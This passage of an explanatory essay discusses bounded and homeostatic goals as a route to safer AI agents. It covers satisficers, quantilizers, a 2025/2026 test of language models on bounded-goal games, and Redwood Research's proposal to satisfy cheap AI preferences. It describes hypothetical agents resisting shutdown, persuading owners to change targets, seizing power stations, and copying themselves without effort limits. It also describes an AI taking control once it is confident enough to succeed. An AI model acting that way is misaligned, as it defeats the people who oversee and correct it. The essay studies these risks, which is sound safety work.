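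The designer could instead score each step by the target in force at that step. The robot then loses nothing by accepting a new target, but it gains a reason to influence the owner. If its charger is broken and its battery is stuck at 5, persuading the owner to lower the target saves it 9 points per step. Pihlakas wants agents that neither resist changes nor cause them, and acknowledges that the details still need work and testing. He would also give the agent goals such as being agreeable and not harming its operators. If the agent learns these extra goals correctly, they would be much of what makes it correctable.

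### Curiosity that returns each day

Pihlakas's approach can also cover learning. He observes that a person's need for novelty may be satisfied for a day and then return, and calls such goals rate-limited. A designer could replace the kitchen robot's open-ended learning signal with a target of four discoveries a day, with no penalty for finding more.

A bounded reward for learning would reduce the conflict between learning and what people want. A robot that has already made four discoveries gains no reward by watching an oil fire. But a robot that has made none gains 7, because its shortage falls from 4 to 3 and the penalty falls from 16 to 9. If turning off the hob earns only 5, this second robot still watches the fire. To prevent that, the designer would have to keep the robot supplied with harmless things to discover, or rank safety above learning.

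Also, a daily limit restricts only the rate of learning, not the total. Four discoveries a day come to 14,600 in ten years, and the robot has a reason to secure a future supply of them. Still, such an agent gains nothing by learning a thousand times faster, which removes one reason to want a thousand times as many computers.

### The second generator

An agent with a finite goal can still want ever more resources to make sure that it meets the goal. Suppose an agent earns 1 if its battery is in range tomorrow and 0 otherwise. It has one generator, which gives it a 0.99 chance of success. A second generator would raise the chance to 0.999, so the expected gain is

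$$0.999 \times 1 - 0.99 \times 1 = 0.009$$

The agent should acquire the second generator unless doing so would reduce its expected reward by more than 0.009. A third might raise the chance of success to 0.9999, which would add 0.0009 to the expected reward. The reward never exceeds 1, but the agent can always gain something by making success more certain, so bounding the reward does not bound the agent's effort. Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* gives the similar example of an agent that has a limited reward for making paperclips and might obsessively count the ones it already has.

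A bounded reward limits the risks worth taking. The agent already has a 99 percent chance of earning a reward of 1, so further improvements can add at most 0.01 to its expected reward. Suppose it could seize a power station, with a 5 percent chance of being caught and left without power. Its chance of success would then be at most 95 percent, so it does better with its one generator. An agent with an unlimited reward for stored energy might accept that risk. However, the protection disappears if the agent with the bounded reward becomes able to seize the power station with less than a 1 percent chance of failure.

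### Making effort costly

The most direct reply is to penalize the agent for effort. If acquiring a generator reduces the reward by 0.01, the second one isn't worth having. But the penalty has to deter harmful actions, and these may take very little effort. For a capable agent, stealing a generator could be easier than earning the money for one.

A commenter on Pihlakas's essay raised a further problem, using the example of an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. Building a fortress around the bin would be too much work for it, but it might rent a server, copy its own code without the part that makes it lazy, and let the copy build the fortress. The commenter argued that having other goals doesn't help, because the AI can pursue them while the copy works.

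Pihlakas agreed that this could happen, but replied that homeostasis is necessary for safety, not sufficient. He added that creating a copy has consequences for the original agent, because it is responsible for what the copy does, and that a proper copy should also have the original's other goals. This is reasonable if people can find the copy and hold the original responsible, or if the harm affects something the original cares about. Otherwise the designer would have to penalize the agent for the effort of everything it sets in motion, which is much harder to measure than its own effort.

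### Looking only a short way ahead

A shorter horizon makes a generator worth less to an agent. If the agent cares only about tomorrow, the second generator is worth 0.009. If it earns 1 for every day its battery is in range, and discounts each day by a factor of 0.99, the same generator is worth $0.009/(1-0.99)$, or 0.9, which is a hundred times as much.

Short horizons also make agents less useful. At a discount factor of 0.5, recharging wasn't worthwhile for the kitchen robot with a nearly empty battery. Short horizons limit how far ahead an agent values outcomes, but the effects of its actions can last longer. An agent that cuts off a hospital's electricity to secure its own battery for tomorrow does lasting damage even though it didn't plan to.

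### Stopping at good enough

Another reply is to build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected reward reaches a threshold instead of searching for the best one. With a threshold of 0.95, an agent with a 0.99 chance of success doesn't need a second generator. But it might still get one, because every plan above the threshold is equally acceptable to it, including seizing the power station if that is likely enough to succeed.

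Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself may turn into a maximiser, an agent that always seeks the highest expected reward, because this is an easy way to reach its threshold. A commenter gave the example of Sally, who is content with an average of 9 paperclips. A coin toss decides whether she gets 8 or goes on to the next round, where she is offered 9 and, if she refuses, 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. If she turns herself into a maximiser, she will refuse the 9 and get 10, so she can expect 9, which meets her threshold.

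Sally, the satisficer in Armstrong's argument, has to change only because her present way of choosing falls short of her threshold. Other commenters pointed out that a satisficer already above its threshold has no incentive to change. Armstrong's argument therefore shows that satisficing permits dangerous plans, and sometimes favours them, but not that satisficers generally have an incentive to become maximisers.

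*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the power-seeking results to satisficers. Suppose three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the agent picks at random among those worth at least 3. Averaged over the possible orders, it has a two-thirds chance of making the choice that keeps two outcomes open. An agent that chose at random among all three would have the same chance, so the example mainly shows that satisficing doesn't remove the tendency. The example is also open to Thorstad's objection to predicting behaviour by counting outcomes.

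A quantilizer is more cautious. It takes an ordinary distribution of actions, such as what people usually do, ranks the actions by expected reward, and picks at random from the top few percent. If it picks from the top 10 percent, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the ordinary distribution, so an action that people take once in a million cases has at most a one in 100,000 chance of being picked. This works only if the ordinary distribution is safe, and rare harms can still add up over many decisions.

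Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, replace the reward with a set of acceptable totals. In their example, an agent has to buy a total of 10 apples and oranges for at most 1 euro each. If $o$ and $a$ are the numbers of oranges and apples and $c$ is the cost, the acceptable set is

$$\{(o,a,c) : o,a \ge 0,\; c \le o+a = 10\}$$

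The algorithm first uses a model of the environment to estimate which expected totals the agent can still reach from each state. At each step it chooses an action, possibly at random, and works out what the agent must achieve afterwards to keep the overall average in the set. Many actions usually qualify, so the designer can make the algorithm prefer cautious ones.

This agent doesn't gain by raising its chance of success from 0.99 to 0.999 if both are acceptable. However, the guarantee covers only averages, so an agent that must sort 10 pieces of fruit on average could toss a coin to decide whether to sort none or 20. The method also requires a correct model of a finite environment in which no state recurs. An agent that doesn't maximize can still cause harm, so the safety of its actions depends on the designer's extra criteria.

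### Machines with something to lose

The agent in the generator example protects its battery to earn a reward, but some researchers want machines to care about their own survival. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as its "meta-goal". They propose robots made of soft materials with built-in sensors, so that a cut in the skin registers as a threat and prompts a repair. Processes resembling homeostasis might then give the robot an equivalent of feelings that it could use to evaluate its own behaviour.

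Instrumental convergence already gives most agents some reason to stay in working order, but the kitchen robot will run its battery flat if that is the best way to finish its last job. A robot whose final goal is to survive would not do this for any job, and a person reaching for the off switch threatens that goal.

A bodily need doesn't have to create this problem. Pihlakas's formula gives at most 0 per step, so if the designer counts a switched-off robot as earning 0, the robot never loses reward by being switched off. A robot that is often short of charge would prefer to be off. If the designer adds 100 to the reward for every step that the robot is on, it can lose up to 100 per step by being switched off. Adding this constant doesn't change the best policy in a task that never ends, but it can determine whether the robot resists shutdown once shutdown is possible.

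Man and Damasio don't expect their machines to be dangerous if they can also know the feelings of others. They suggest two rules for robots, to feel good and to feel empathy, and claim that an "obligatory link" between a robot's feelings and those of others would make it behave ethically. *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, a Science News report on the proposal, calls this a bit optimistic. It also notes that in Isaac Asimov's fiction, the laws of robotics put protecting humans and obeying them above self-protection.

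Linking an agent's own drive to another's suffering matters more than giving it knowledge of that suffering, since an agent can understand suffering without minding it. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) explores such a link in agents with vulnerable bodies and a drive-reduction reward. For the kitchen robot, a designer could add the owner's hunger and body temperature to the robot's own drive. The robot would then have a reason to feed the owner, but also to interrupt a fast or stop the owner from swimming in winter. People want many things that take their bodies away from a set point, so coupling bodily states covers only a small part of what they value.

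### Language models with bounded goals

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026; first released in 2025) tested whether two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, respect bounded goals when they have them. Each model played four simple text games, with ten runs of 100 steps per game. At every step, it received its past actions and separate rewards for each objective, and answered with one or two numbers.

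In the first game, models harvested a renewable resource. With a full stock of 20 units, a model could take 5 at every step and the stock would always grow back. In one run, GPT-4o mini took 2, 3 and 4 units in a repeating cycle even though the stock was full. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, which slowed regrowth.

In the second game, the model had to keep a single level near its target while random changes pushed it up and down. Both models mostly succeeded. The third game had two such levels, and both models sometimes kept raising one far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both levels sensibly for about 40 steps, then drove the second one 227 units above its target of 100. In another run, it increased its consumption by 5 units at almost every step, reached 325 per step, and ended nearly 11,000 units above the target.

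The fourth game had no targets. The models could divide up to 10 units per step between two objectives, with diminishing returns for each and a penalty for imbalance. Both models tended to put everything into one objective. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started fairly balanced but ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. Its last ten units earned less than 1 point, while the penalty for imbalance was 460. An explicit hint to balance the objectives helped but didn't prevent every failure.

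The target games also awarded 1 point for each unit consumed, so they were not pure tests of homeostatic goals. Outside a band of 10 units around the target, they deducted 10 points for each unit of deviation. A model that understood the rewards might stay near the top of the band, but it would have no reason to go far above it. At the end of the run in which it overshot a target by 227 units, GPT-4o mini gained 3 points for consuming 3 more units of that resource and lost about 2,270 for the deviation. The reward for consumption may have suggested to the model that more was better, but it was too small to make the overshoot worthwhile.

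Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations, including tendencies to repeat recent actions and to fall back on unlimited maximisation. Repetition seems the simpler explanation because it fits both the cycle of 2, 3 and 4, which maximised nothing, and the steady increases of 5, which continued a pattern already in the conversation.

The study gives selected examples and no overall failure rates, so it doesn't establish how common these failures are. Both models are small and date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. More importantly, the models only received the rewards as text and were not trained to increase them. The results therefore provide little evidence about agents trained on bounded rewards. The simulated agent that Laurencon and colleagues trained on homeostatic reward did settle near its set points, and its fatigue fell as it learned where the resources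 were. Its task was much simpler in one respect, since nothing rewarded it for consuming more.

### Satisfying preferences that cost little

Training may also give an AI a bounded goal that nobody intended, such as a wish for high scores. In 2026, *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that developers should consider granting such wishes when this takes few resources, as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. It compares these wishes to hunger, since almost anyone, wicked or not, will lie or steal if that is the only way to eat.

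Developers usually respond to bad behaviour by training against it, but Redwood Research worries that this may teach an AI to hide the behaviour better without removing the desire behind it. If an AI wants high scores, developers could instead promise it the top score for each task it completes without subversion, plus a small bonus for good work. If it wants the score to be used in training, they could compute the training update but never use the updated model.

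To find the right payment, developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and, say, a 99 percent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, and adjust the payment until the AI was indifferent. An AI that had only cheap preferences and trusted the developers completely would then try to take control only if it was more than 99 percent sure of succeeding. If it believed there was an 80 percent chance that the developers would keep paying, that threshold would fall to about 79 percent.

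The reasoning is the same as for the agent with one generator, which had at most 0.01 to gain from seizing a power station. It doesn't apply to an open-ended learning drive, because we can't easily give such an agent enough to leave it with almost nothing more to gain. It would apply much better to a wish for a few new puzzles a day, which we could easily satisfy.

The procedure depends on finding out what the AI wants. Redwood Research tried a version of it twice on Claude Opus 4.6, offering a choice between a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for good work, and a 90 percent chance of something cheap that the model preferred. The model largely denied having such preferences, and in one trial it reluctantly chose the donation. These responses are little evidence of whether it has such preferences, because an AI with hidden preferences might respond the same way.

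Satisfying an AI's easily satisfied preferences could also make matters worse. If its motives are 90 percent a wish for high scores and 10 percent a wish for power, satisfying the first leaves the second to drive its behavior, although the AI would still fear losing its reward. The AI might also work less hard, and training it to try harder could leave it dissatisfied with the same reward. Redwood Research recommends testing for a loss of usefulness before wide deployment, and doesn't expect the method to contain an AI vastly more powerful than humanity. Such an AI could be almost certain of succeeding if it tried to take control, so even a very small unsatisfied wish might make the attempt worthwhile.
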